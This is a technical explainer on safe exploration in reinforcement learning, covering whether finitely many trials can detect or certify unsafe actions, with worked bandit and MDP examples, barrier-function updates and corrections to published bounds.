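# Safe exploration in unknown Markov decision processes: can finitely many trials certify which actions are unsafe?

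## What it means to certify that an action is unsafe

Safe exploration is the problem of learning how an environment behaves without causing too much harm. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the learner) takes actions, observes what follows and adjusts its behaviour. The learner starts without a description of the environment, so it finds out what an action does mostly by taking it, and some of the actions it takes may cause damage.

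Suppose a warehouse robot can turn corners slowly or fast. Slow turns never harm it, but fast turns snap its axle once in 1,000 uses on average, and this rate is unknown. If the axle snaps, the learner can add the fast turn to a list of actions to avoid. If the axle is still whole after 1,000 fast turns, it is much less clear what to conclude. We can therefore ask whether finitely many trials will reveal every unsafe action, and whether the learner can determine when its list is complete. Under fairly mild conditions, the list does become complete after finitely many trials, but without some outside knowledge of the environment, the learner cannot determine from the data when this has happened.

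### States, actions and damage

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state s and action a, fixed probabilities for the next state. These probabilities do not depend on how the state s was reached. A robot's state might record its position and its load. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state, possibly at random. Most MDPs also have a reward, a number that the learner tries to maximize over time, but the safety verdicts below do not depend on it. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard learning problem, in which the learner knows the states and actions but not the probabilities, and can only sample from them by acting.

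Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, add a damage signal to this model. After each step the learner observes a 1 if something unsafe just happened and a 0 if not. In their strictest version, a policy is acceptable only if damage almost surely (with probability one) never occurs, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of damage makes a policy unacceptable.

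The unit they judge is the state-action pair, meaning one action taken in one state, since a fast turn might be harmless for an empty robot and harmful for a full one. A pair is unsafe if no later behaviour can bring the probability of damage down to zero. In symbols, with π ranging over every policy the learner could follow afterwards, the pair (s, a) is unsafe when

min over π of P_π(damage at some step | start in s, take a) > 0.

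The minimum does real work here. A move that leaves the robot at the edge of a loading dock counts as safe if some way of driving on from there never ends in a fall, even though plenty of careless ways do. And a move that damages nothing can still be unsafe. Suppose a ramp is too steep to stop on and ends in a bend that the robot can only take fast. Driving onto the ramp is harmless in itself, but every continuation then carries the one-in-1,000 risk, so the pair "top of the ramp, drive down" is unsafe and the evidence for it arrives a step late. Castellano and colleagues split the definition along these lines: an unsafe pair either can cause damage at once or can lead to a state in which every action is unsafe. They call the longest wait for the damage the lag of the MDP. (If the robot could park at the foot of the ramp forever, the pair would count as safe. Usefulness plays no part in the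 definition.)

Whether a pair is unsafe therefore depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. This makes safety hard to determine from samples, which are good evidence of how likely outcomes are but poor evidence of whether an outcome is impossible or just very unlikely.

### Four promises

Theorems about such learners promise different things, and a weak promise is easy to mistake for a strong one. For the robot they come to this:

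- Detection means that by some finite time the fast turn and every other unsafe action are on the robot's list, whether or not the learner can tell that this time has come.
- Certification means that the learner can stop after, say, 5,000 trials and state, with at most a 1% chance of error, that the list is complete and correct.
- A PAC guarantee ("probably approximately correct") means that an engineer can compute, before the robot moves, how many trials will give it a nearly best driving policy with 99% probability.
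- An asymptotic guarantee means that the robot's driving becomes right in the limit, with no trial count fixed in advance.

Detection and certification differ only in what the learner can know, but the difference is large. In *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) studied the simplest case, a set of actions with no states, and let the learner drop an action the first time it failed. A faulty action is then tried at most 1/p times on average, where p is its probability of failing. For the fast turn, that is 1,000 uses. Castellano and colleagues note that this bound depends on failure probabilities the learner does not know, so although the figure of 1,000 is correct, nobody in the warehouse knows enough to state it. Their 2021 paper extends the result to MDPs, where the learner finds every unsafe pair in finite expected time but still does not know the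 probabilities needed to calculate the bound.

A PAC guarantee is hard to give because its bound must be fixed before the robot moves. In the definition that Alur and colleagues use, the bound N may depend on the number of states, the number of actions, the size of the task description, the tolerated margin and the tolerated chance of failure, but not on the transition probabilities. With the chosen confidence, at most N of the policies that the learner ever outputs may fall short of the best by more than the margin, though some of these could come late. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) study certificates that a given policy reaches its target with probability one. They set a stronger requirement, that after N samples each further certificate must be correct with the chosen probability. They prove that no such N exists if it may depend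 only on the size of the problem and the chance of failure.

A PAC guarantee about a policy's score also does not establish whether the fast turn is safe. Suppose a snapped axle lowers the score by one point and the margin is a hundredth of a point. A policy that drives perfectly except for one fast turn per shift then loses a thousandth of a point on average, which is well within the margin.

An asymptotic guarantee does not bound the number of trials needed. It is still fairly strong for a finite list of actions, because such a list cannot approach correctness by ever smaller amounts. If it converges to the correct list, it is exactly right from some trial onwards, which is detection. Something similar can hold for policies. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner whose task is to reach a target outputs only optimal policies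 from some stage on, with probability one. The number of that stage appears only in the proof, not in the algorithm.

### Proof of harm and proof of safety

Suppose a fast turn ends with a snapped axle. If the damage signal is accurate and the turn caused the break, the probability of damage is above zero. The action is therefore unsafe by definition, no matter how many later turns end without damage. Now suppose the turn ends without damage. That outcome is almost as likely for an action that fails once in 1,000 uses, or once in a million, as for one that never fails.

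If each use of an action fails independently with probability p, the probability of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For n = 1,000, this equals one half when p = 1 − 2^(−1/1000), or about 0.0007. An action that fails on average seven times in 10,000 uses therefore has an even chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure. The robot's fast turn, which fails with probability 0.001, has a 37% chance.

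| Failure probability per use | Chance that 1,000 trials are all clean | Trials for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004% | about 300 |
| 0.001 | 37% | about 3,000 |
| 0.0007 | 50% | about 4,300 |
| 0.0001 | 90% | about 30,000 |
| 0.000001 | 99.9% | about 3 million |

More trials let the learner detect the smaller failure probabilities further down the table, but any finite number of trials can miss a failure probability that is small enough. For example, an action that fails once in 100 million uses will get through a million uses without failing 99% of the time. The last column can therefore certify an action only if the learner already knows the smallest nonzero failure probability that can occur.

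Medicine has the same problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods guide for people who pool clinical studies, warns that "zero events detected" does not show that a treatment is free of the suspected effect. A reviewer can instead apply the rule of three. After n patients without an event, for n above 30, the 95% confidence interval for the event's probability runs from 0 to 3/n. For 1,000 clean turns the upper end is 0.003, three times the true failure rate of the fast turn. More clean trials shrink the interval, but it always includes some positive values. The guide also recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were and how long the studies ran. For the robot, these correspond to the quality of the damage signal and the lag.

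Finitely many observations can prove an action unsafe even when the damage comes later, but the proof takes more steps. If the axle snaps during a fast turn at the bend, the learner has proved only that the fast turn there is unsafe. To prove that the ramp is unsafe, it must have seen the ramp lead to the bend and seen damage from every action available there. Proving a state-action pair safe is different because the learner would have to establish that certain events cannot happen.

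A learner that flags a state-action pair only on this kind of proof never flags a safe one, so its list of unsafe pairs is always correct, even when it is empty at the start. The hard part of certification is showing that the list is also complete.

All of this depends on the definition setting the tolerated failure rate at zero. If the engineers decide to tolerate one failure in 500 uses, a single snapped axle no longer proves that the action is unsafe, and a verdict of either safe or unsafe has to rest on statistical evidence.

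### Three kinds of access

The number of trials needed to reach a verdict, and what those trials do to the robot, depend on how the learner is allowed to collect them. *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade, 2003) distinguishes three arrangements, and *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) defines these and a few intermediate ones.

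The most permissive form of access is free queries, also known as a generative model. The learner can name any state and action and receive a sample of what happens next. A faithful simulator provides this, as would a set of identical robots that technicians could put in any position under any load.

With episodes and resets, the learner acts for a while from a starting state and then returns to it. The robot goes back to its charging dock, with a new axle if it needs one. The learner has to travel to whatever it wants to test, which can take many runs. If one run in 50 brings a loaded robot to the far bend, and it gets a single turn there each time, then 1,000 trials of that turn take about 50,000 runs. With free queries, the same trials take 1,000 calls. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe an intermediate form, the local simulator, which lets the learner return to any state it has already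 visited. That would help a good deal in the warehouse, since the learner would have to reach the far bend only once to be able to return to it directly.

The last setting is a single continuous run in which the robot is never reset. Kakade calls this the most challenging setting. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that the learner can recover from any error. In their counterexample, "Heaven or Hell", one action leads permanently to high reward and the other to low reward, and the learner cannot tell beforehand which is which. Proof that an action is unsafe loses most of its value in this setting, because the snapped axle that shows the fast turn was unsafe also prevents the robot from testing the remaining actions.

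A learner with one kind of access can simulate any weaker kind, but not a stronger one. With free queries, it can simulate an episode by querying the start state and then each state it gets back. With resets, it can simulate a single life by never resetting. The strongest impossibility proofs therefore hold even for free queries, and the most useful algorithms need only a single life.

Damage depends partly on luck, so the number of broken axles is a noisy measure of how much risk a learner took. Castellano and colleagues instead count exposure, the number of times the learner takes an unsafe action, whether or not damage follows. Every fast turn counts, even though on average 999 of every 1,000 do the robot no damage. Exposure uses only computing time in a simulator, but when the learner has a single life, each unsafe action could end the run.

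### Limits on expected cost

A large related literature limits average harm. In a constrained MDP, each step carries a cost, and a policy is acceptable if its expected total cost stays below a threshold. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) studies learners that can sample any action in any state. It gives a bound of about SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, up to logarithmic factors, for finding a policy within ε of the best reward that exceeds the limit by at most ε. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and γ, the discount factor, sets how far ahead the learner looks. If the policy must not exceed the limit at all, the bound becomes SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²), where ζ, the Slater constant, is how far below the limit the most cautious policy stays. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) gives bounds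 of the same form for episodes of H steps, SAH³/ε² and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), and *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) lists others for linear and average-reward versions. None of the formulas quoted here contains a smallest transition probability, because an event too rare to appear in the samples is also too rare to change an average of bounded costs by much. For the same reason, these results don't identify any action as unsafe. If a snapped axle has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01 per shift, a policy with one fast turn per shift is acceptable.

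Setting the limit to zero makes the two problems equivalent by definition, since, as Castellano and colleagues note, zero expected damage is the same condition as almost surely no damage. The sample bounds do not carry over, however. No policy can do less than zero damage, so ζ is zero and the bound for strict compliance becomes infinite. Liu and colleagues assume a positive limit. Their strict guarantee also covers only the final policy, so the policies tried during learning may break the limit. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) also require the expected cost to stay under the limit in every episode of learning. For that they need prior knowledge because, they write, no policy can be certified as safe without structural assumptions. This knowledge includes a model of the dynamics with a known error bound and at least one policy that is safe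 under every model within that bound.

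## Slot machines that sometimes cause damage

The question is easiest to study in an environment with a single state, because actions cannot change the state and any damage shows at once. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" or slot machine. In each round, the learner pulls one of K machines and sees whether it causes damage. Machine a does so with a fixed probability μ_a, regardless of earlier pulls. For the warehouse robot, the machines could be K manoeuvres that it performs on the spot, with a technician standing by to repair it after an accident.

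Castellano and colleagues solve this case in their 2021 paper before turning to MDPs. M of the K machines are unsafe, and the learner knows neither M nor any of the probabilities. It keeps a list of the machines it has not yet ruled out and pulls only those. The engineers choose a tolerance μ that determines which machines count as unsafe. If μ is zero, a machine is unsafe if it can ever cause damage, while a tolerance of 0.1 makes it unsafe only if it causes damage more than 10% of the time.

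### Dropping a machine at its first damage

With zero tolerance, the learner follows the rule from the 2020 paper and drops a machine the first time that machine causes damage, so it never drops a safe one.

To find the expected exposure, take one unsafe machine and count its pulls. The learner makes the nth pull only if the first n − 1 were clean, which has probability (1 − μ_a)^(n−1). Adding these probabilities over all n gives the expected number of pulls before removal:

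1 + (1 − μ_a) + (1 − μ_a)² + … = 1/μ_a.

Exposure counts the pulls of all the unsafe machines together, so at any time

expected exposure ≤ 1/μ_1 + 1/μ_2 + … + 1/μ_M.

If three machines fail 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time, the bound is 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 pulls, and the machine that fails least often accounts for 1,000 of them. But the three machines cause at most three accidents, however rarely they fail, because each unsafe machine leaves the list after it causes damage once.

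The exposure bound holds however the learner chooses among the candidates, even if it pulls the same safe machine forever. Such a learner has no exposure, but it also never finds an unsafe machine. Castellano and colleagues therefore need an assumption about exploration to prove detection.

### How long the search takes

They assume that the next pull is each candidate with probability at least λ divided by the number of candidates, for some fixed λ > 0. Choosing uniformly at random gives λ = 1. Let μ_low be a lower bound on the failure probabilities of the unsafe machines.

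The proof divides the search into M stages, each of which ends when the learner finds another unsafe machine. After i discoveries, K − i candidates remain and M − i of them are unsafe. The next pull therefore causes damage with probability at least λ × μ_low × (M − i)/(K − i), and the stage lasts at most the reciprocal of that on average. Adding up the stages gives a bound on the expected detection time:

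E[T] ≤ (1/(λ μ_low)) × [K/M + (K−1)/(M−1) + … + (K−M+1)/1].

Suppose there are 20 machines, of which four fail 1% of the time and 16 never fail, and the learner chooses uniformly.

| Unsafe machines left to find | Candidates | Average pulls to find the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 500 |
| 3 | 19 | 633 |
| 2 | 18 | 900 |
| 1 | 17 | 1,700 |

The search takes 3,733 pulls on average. Only 400 of these expose the learner to unsafe machines, and the other 3,333 go to safe ones. Finding the last unsafe machine takes almost half of the total time, because by then 16 of every 17 pulls go to safe machines.

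The sum in brackets equals M + (K − M)H_M, where H_M is the harmonic sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M. In the February 2023 revision of their paper, Castellano and colleagues replace H_M with ln(M + 1), reasoning that H_M is at most ln(M + 1). H_M is actually larger than ln(M + 1), so the printed bound is too small. With two machines, one of them unsafe, a learner that chooses uniformly at random spends half its pulls on the unsafe machine and needs 2/μ pulls on average to find it, where μ is that machine's failure probability. The printed bound gives (1 + ln 2)/μ, about 1.69/μ. In the example with 20 machines, it gives about 2,975 pulls, well below the true average of 3,733.

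Replacing ln(M + 1) with 1 + ln M corrects the bound, which is then about 4,220 pulls in the example. Another version of the paper, which treats only uniform choice, gives the correct bound K × H_M/μ_low. The error does not affect the main claim that the expected detection time is finite, because the sum in brackets is finite for any number of machines.

### Tolerating a small failure rate

Now suppose the engineers accept any machine that fails at most 10% of the time. The learner then has to weigh accidents against clean pulls. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the standard tool for this, the sequential probability ratio test. The test compares two hypotheses after every observation and stops as soon as the data favour one strongly enough.

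The test needs a gap between its hypotheses. Castellano and colleagues compare "this machine fails with probability at most μ − ε" with "this machine fails with probability above μ". The engineers choose ε, the width of the gap. They also choose α, the highest probability they will accept of rejecting a machine that fails with probability at most μ − ε.

Each machine has a score that starts at zero. A pull that causes damage adds ln(μ/(μ − ε)), and a clean pull subtracts ln((1 − μ + ε)/(1 − μ)). The learner drops the machine when its score reaches ln(1/α). With μ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.05, a damaging pull adds 0.693, a clean pull subtracts 0.054 and the threshold is about 3.0. At these values, the learner drops a new machine after five damaging pulls in a row, and about 13 clean pulls cancel one damaging pull.

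The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the observed results if the machine fails at rate μ and their probability if it fails at rate μ − ε. Two guarantees follow.

An unsafe machine's score rises on average with every pull. If the learner keeps pulling the machine, by the law of large numbers the score eventually passes any threshold with probability one, and the learner drops the machine.

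With α = 0.05, every sequence of results that pushes the score over the threshold is at least 20 times as probable for a machine that fails at rate μ as for one that fails at rate μ − ε. The total probability of these sequences is at most 1 at rate μ, so it is at most 1/20 at rate μ − ε. If a machine fails at exactly rate μ − ε, the learner therefore keeps it forever with probability at least 95%. This probability is even higher for a machine that fails less often.

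Wald's original test can declare a machine safe or unsafe, but this version can only declare it unsafe. If the learner could also declare a machine safe, it would sometimes do so for an unsafe machine that happened to cause little damage in early trials, and it would no longer detect unsafe machines with probability one. The drawback is that the learner never finishes testing a safe machine.

### How many pulls the test needs

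For a machine at the limit of tolerance, the score rises per pull by an average of

kl(μ, μ − ε) = μ ln(μ/(μ − ε)) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − μ + ε)).

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how quickly data separate two probabilities. Scores rise faster for machines that fail more often than μ. Castellano and colleagues divide the threshold by this average to bound the expected number of pulls before an unsafe machine is removed by 1 + ln(1/α)/kl(μ, μ − ε). The bound is about 146 pulls with the values above, and about 1,180 if ε is 0.02 instead.

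These figures are also slightly too low. The proof, which goes back to the 2020 paper, treats the final pull as if it raised the score by the average amount. In fact the score only rises when there is damage, so the final pull always adds the full ln(μ/(μ − ε)). An extreme choice of slack makes the error obvious. With μ = 0.1, ε = 0.0999 and α = 0.05, the printed bound is about six pulls. A machine that fails barely more than 10% of the time takes about ten pulls on average to cause any damage at all, and the learner cannot drop it before then. Allowing for the full final step gives a correct bound:

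expected pulls ≤ [ln(1/α) + ln(μ/(μ − ε))] / kl(μ, μ − ε).

| Slack ε (μ = 0.1, α = 0.05) | Added by damage | Subtracted by a clean pull | Printed bound | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.693 | 0.054 | 146 | 179 |
| 0.02 | 0.223 | 0.022 | about 1,180 | about 1,270 |
| 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.011 | about 5,070 | about 5,250 |

For small ε, halving the slack roughly quadruples the number of pulls. Li and Cheung (2026), in *Pure Exploration for a Good Policy in Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Feedback*, find the same dependence in the related problem of deciding whether any policy earns an expected reward of at least μ_0 per episode. When the best policy earns V* > μ_0, the number of episodes grows as 1/(V* − μ_0)², and they prove that no algorithm can avoid this term. Das, Azize and Basu, in *Safely Optimal*, show that identifying the best safe policy exactly is statistically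 unstable when the safety constraints are unknown.

The slack gives the engineers a bound that depends only on numbers they chose. Under zero tolerance, the corresponding figure was 1/μ_a, which nobody knows. The expected exposure across all machines is at most M times the bound for one machine, and M is at most K.

While any unsafe machine remains, each pull goes to an unsafe machine with probability at least λ/(K − M + 1), so the expected detection time is at most (K − M + 1)/λ times the exposure bound. Suppose four of 20 machines fail more than 10% of the time, the other 16 fail at most 5% of the time, and ε is 0.05. If machines are chosen uniformly, the corrected bounds are about 714 pulls of unsafe machines and about 12,100 pulls in total.

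The learner also drops some good machines. On average, it keeps at least 95% of those that meet the stricter standard, but with 16 such machines the chance of dropping at least one can be as high as 56%. There are more accidents too, because a machine just above the limit can cause about 18 before the learner drops it, and machines that stay on the list keep causing damage at their tolerated rates.

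The two algorithms coincide in the limit as ε approaches μ. The stricter standard approaches a failure rate of zero, and the amount that damage adds to the score grows without bound, so the learner drops every machine at its first accident, whatever the value of α.

Few bandit algorithms limit themselves to finitely many pulls of unsafe machines. *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) studies a learner that wants the highest reward available from machines whose average risk is below a threshold. The learner judges each machine optimistically on both reward and risk, and its number of unsafe pulls grows without limit, but only logarithmically in the number of rounds. A learner that wants the best long-run reward must avoid discarding the best safe machine because of a few unlucky pulls, so it has to keep returning to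 doubtful ones. Castellano and colleagues avoid these repeated pulls by accepting that their learner will permanently discard some good machines.

### A simulation with 1,000 machines

Castellano and colleagues measured this trade-off by simulating 1,000 machines with a tolerance of 10%. They drew each machine's failure rate uniformly between 0 and 20%, so about half were unsafe. The learner chose uniformly among the candidates, and the researchers averaged 16 runs for each of several values of α and ε.

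Larger values of α and ε reduced exposure because the learner needed less evidence to drop an unsafe machine. They also made it drop more safe machines.

The measure of how many safe machines the learner keeps counts only those that meet the stricter standard, which makes the loss look smaller than it is. With ε = 0.05, about 250 of the 1,000 machines fail between 5% and 10% of the time. The engineers would accept all of them, but neither the guarantee nor the measure covers them. Castellano and colleagues call the test inconclusive in this range. Under the scoring rule, gains and losses balance at a failure rate of about 7.2%. Above that rate the score drifts upward, so the learner eventually drops the machine with probability one. About 138 acceptable machines in the simulation have failure rates between 7.2% and 10%, and the learner would eventually drop all of them.

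The 2020 paper used essentially the same set-up but recorded the probability of a safe result, so its requirement of 0.9 is equivalent to the later tolerance of 0.1. In that paper, Castellano and colleagues also plotted exposure and the share of safe machines kept over time, and both levelled off. For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, they counted the pulls each unsafe machine needed. Most needed fewer than the bound on the average number of pulls, though a few needed more.

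The average was below the bound because most of the unsafe machines had failure rates well above the limit. With these settings, a machine that fails 20% of the time lasts between about 24 and 31 pulls on average, while one that fails exactly 10% of the time lasts between 111 and 145. Castellano and colleagues note that the bound becomes tight when the failure rates lie at the limits of the test.

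In the later simulation, the researchers took the final measurements after the learner had found every unsafe machine. They could identify that point only because they had set the failure rates themselves.

### When the learner may stop

Neither algorithm includes an instruction to stop. In a University of Pittsburgh statement (2023), co-author Bazerque said that the research challenges the belief that learning safe actions takes an unlimited number of trials. His point holds for trials on unsafe machines, because the expected number of those trials is finite. The total number of trials is still unlimited, because the learner keeps testing the machines that remain.

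Certification also requires a stopping rule. Fixed-confidence pure exploration, a branch of bandit theory, studies this problem. In *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (2025), an algorithm has a sampling rule, which chooses the next machine, and a stopping rule, which ends the trial. The engineers fix the allowed probability of a wrong answer, δ, and the aim is to stop after as few samples as possible.

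When the tolerance is positive, Wald's two-sided test provides a stopping rule. With μ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.05 as before, the learner now also declares a machine safe when its score falls to −ln 400, or about −6.0. An unsafe machine is then declared safe with probability at most 1/400, so the chance of making this error on any of 20 machines is at most 5%. For a machine that fails no more than 5% of the time, the test ends after at most about 362 pulls on average. The learner can now finish, but it no longer detects unsafe machines with probability one.

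With zero tolerance, the scoring rule has no second hypothesis to work with unless someone supplies it. Suppose the manufacturer guarantees that any machine that can fail at all does so at least 1% of the time. An unsafe machine then gets through n pulls without damage with probability at most 0.99^n. For 20 machines and a total error of at most 5%, the learner needs

20 × 0.99^n ≤ 0.05,

and the smallest n that satisfies this is 597. The learner pulls each machine until it causes damage or completes 597 clean pulls, and then stops. With at least 95% probability its list of unsafe machines is complete, and the list contains no safe machines in any case.

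More generally, for K machines, a floor q on the failure probability of unsafe machines and a permitted error δ, each machine needs about ln(K/δ)/q clean pulls. This number depends only weakly on K, since even a single machine would need 299. It depends much more on q, and lowering the floor from 1% to 0.1% would raise the requirement for each of the 20 machines to 5,989 clean pulls.

In the earlier example, where four of the 20 machines fail 1% of the time, the list is complete after about 3,700 pulls on average. The learner needs about 9,950 pulls before it can confirm this and stop, so most of the pulls come after it has found the last unsafe machine.

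The certificate is reliable only if the floor is correct. If a machine fails once in 1,000 pulls on average, it has a 55% chance of completing 597 pulls without damage. The learner would then certify it as safe and could not detect the mistake from the data.

Separating a failure rate of 1% from zero takes fewer pulls than separating two positive rates that are equally far apart. It takes 299 accident-free pulls of a single machine to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. In the one-sided test, it can take more than 5,000 pulls to distinguish a machine that fails 10% of the time from one that fails 9% of the time. This is because a single accident rules out a rate of zero, while accidents are normal at both 9% and 10% and only their frequency differs.

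Without a floor on an unsafe machine's probability of causing damage, no stopping rule works, even one that adapts to what the learner sees. Suppose that when no machine can cause damage, the learner stops and correctly declares them all safe with probability at least 95%. Then there is some number n such that it does so within n pulls with probability at least 94%. Now replace one machine with one that causes damage with probability 1/(100n) on each pull. The chance of any damage in the first n pulls is at most 1%, and without damage the learner sees exactly what it would have seen before. It therefore declares the unsafe machine safe with probability at least 93%.

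The general theory of pure exploration gives the same answer. *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* cites a lower bound on the expected number of samples of roughly ln(1/δ) times a constant that depends on how hard it is to rule out the nearest wrong answer. For one perfect machine and a floor q, this constant is 1/(−ln(1 − q)). With a floor of 1% and an error of 5%, the bound is about 298 pulls, compared with 299 under the simple rule. As q approaches zero, the constant grows without limit.

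## Finding every unsafe state-action pair with a barrier function

Dropping a slot machine after its first accident works because the accident comes from the machine just pulled. In an MDP, an action may cause damage later. If the robot's axle snaps in the bend at the foot of the steep ramp, the same rule would ban the fast turn there but still let the robot drive onto the ramp. The robot would soon return to the bend with no allowed action left.

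Castellano and colleagues solve this problem in the second half of their 2021 paper. Their algorithm maintains a barrier function, a table that should end up with 0 for each state-action pair after which the robot can stay safe forever and −∞ for every other pair. Their main claim, that the table becomes correct after a finite expected number of queries, is sound, but two of the theorem's conditions need tightening.

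### An infinite penalty for damage

Let D be the damage signal, which has to be 0 at every step with probability one. A fixed penalty for damage would not enforce this, because a large enough reward can outweigh a small chance of any fixed penalty. Castellano and colleagues therefore add ln(1 − D) to the reward. This term is ln 1 = 0 after a clean step and ln 0 = −∞ after damage. If the learner takes action a in state s and then follows policy π, the penalised value is

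E_π[ sum over t of (γ^t R_{t+1} + ln(1 − D_{t+1})) | start in s, take a ],

where R is the reward and γ the discount factor. If π has any chance of causing damage, however small, the average includes −∞ and is therefore −∞ itself. If π has no such chance, the penalties are all zero and only the reward remains. A policy that maximizes the penalised value is therefore the best of the policies that never cause damage, provided there are any.

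Damage with zero probability must not affect the expectation, so zero times −∞ has to equal zero. In the 2021 paper, this follows from the standard definition of an expectation. A precursor, *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020), uses a finite penalty and lets it grow without limit.

If rewards are bounded, the penalised value splits into two parts:

penalised value = expected discounted reward + B^π(s, a),

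where B^π(s, a) is the expected sum of the penalties alone and is always either 0 or −∞. (Castellano and colleagues print the penalised value on both sides of this equation. That is also true, because adding 0 or −∞ a second time changes nothing.) The split is simple mathematically, but it means that the learner can work out what is safe without knowing the reward.

B* is the largest value of B^π over all policies. It is 0 exactly when the pair is safe, meaning that some way of continuing never causes damage. A policy that only chooses pairs with B* = 0 never causes damage. The barrier of a single policy is less useful, since B^π can be −∞ for a careless driver at the edge of a loading dock even though a careful driver would be safe there.

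Castellano and colleagues also show in *Assured RL* that B^π is 0 exactly when the probability of ever causing damage under π is zero. This probability can be written recursively as the chance of damage on this step plus the average probability of damage from the next state-action pair onwards. The barrier records only whether the probability is zero, so the learner never has to estimate its size.

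### From the Bellman equation to the update rule

A Bellman equation expresses the value of a decision in terms of the values available one step later. For the barrier it is

B*(s, a) = E[ ln(1 − D) + max over a′ of B*(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state. The maximum is 0 if the next state has at least one safe action. The expectation is 0 only if every possible outcome gives 0. In other words, a pair is safe if none of its possible outcomes causes damage and each of them leaves the robot with at least one safe action.

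The learner does not know the probabilities in the expectation, so it uses one sampled outcome at a time:

B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + ln(1 − d) + max over a′ of B(s′, a′),

where d is the damage it has just observed. Every entry starts at 0. An entry changes to −∞ if the learner sees damage, or if it sees the pair lead to a state whose actions it has already flagged. Once an entry is −∞ it stays there, because nothing added to −∞ can bring it back.

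Starting from zeros is necessary because the Bellman equation also has a false solution. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano and Min, 2024) notes this solution for deterministic systems.

The full algorithm assumes that the learner can freely query state-action pairs. At each step, it picks a pair uniformly at random from those it has not flagged, samples an outcome and applies the update.

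### Three states by hand

Suppose the ramp has three states. At the top, the robot can park, which keeps it there, or descend. On the slope it can only roll on, and in the bend it can only turn fast, which snaps the axle once in 1,000 turns. After the turn, a lift takes the robot back to the top, and a technician repairs the axle if necessary. Any damage comes two steps after the robot leaves the top.

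The table follows one possible series of queries. The three terms in each calculation are the old entry, the penalty and the best entry in the next state.

| Query | Outcome | Calculation | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Top, descend | Reaches the slope | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |
| 2. Bend, turn fast | No damage, returns to the top | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |
| 3. Bend, turn fast | Axle snaps, returns to the top | 0 − ∞ + 0 | −∞ |
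| 4. Top, descend | Reaches the slope | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |
| 5. Slope, roll on | Reaches the bend | 0 + 0 − ∞ | −∞ |
| 6. Top, descend | Reaches the slope | 0 + 0 − ∞ | −∞ |
| 7. Top, park | Stays at the top | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |

The fourth query changes nothing, even though the learner has already seen the axle snap, because the update considers only the next state and the learner has not yet marked the slope as unsafe. The unsafe label has to move back one state at a time, from the bend to the slope and then to the decision to descend. Parking keeps its 0 because the robot can continue to park, whatever the entry for descending is.

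The first flag takes almost all the queries. With four pairs to choose from, a query has a 1/4 × 1/1,000 chance of snapping the axle, so the first flag takes 4,000 queries on average. The learner then needs an average of three more queries to flag the slope and two more to flag the descent, for an average total of 4,005.

### Why every flag is correct

The learner never flags a safe pair, and the proof is by induction. Every entry starts at 0, which is the correct value for a safe pair. Suppose every safe pair still has entry 0 after t queries, and the learner then queries a safe pair. By the definition of safety, some way of continuing from that pair has no chance of damage. The query therefore causes no damage and leads to a state with at least one safe action. That action's entry is 0 by assumption, so the maximum in the update is 0 and the queried pair keeps its 0. A query changes only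 the queried pair's entry, so every safe pair still has entry 0 after t + 1 queries.

The argument depends only on whether the probability of damage is zero, so it holds however rare the damage is and in whatever order the learner queries the pairs. But it needs an accurate damage signal. If the sensor has even a tiny chance of a false alarm on each query, the learner will eventually flag every pair, because it keeps querying unflagged pairs forever and never withdraws a flag.

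### Lag and layers

The learner also has to flag all the unsafe pairs, and how long this takes depends on how many steps back from the damage it has to trace them. The unsafe states form layers that measure this distance. A state is in layer 1 if every action there can cause damage at once. It is in a later layer if it is in none of the earlier ones and each of its actions can either cause damage at once or lead to an earlier layer. The lag L is the number of these layers. The safe states form layer L + 1 and may still have some unsafe actions. On the ramp, the bend is layer 1, the slope is layer 2 and the top is safe, so L = 2.

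Let S and A be the numbers of states and actions, so that there are SA pairs, and let T be the number of queries until the table equals B*. If p_min is a floor under every positive transition probability, Castellano and colleagues prove that

E[T] ≤ (L + 1) × (SA/p_min) × ln(SA + 1).

With 10 states, two actions, p_min = 0.1 and L = 3, the bound is about 2,440 queries.

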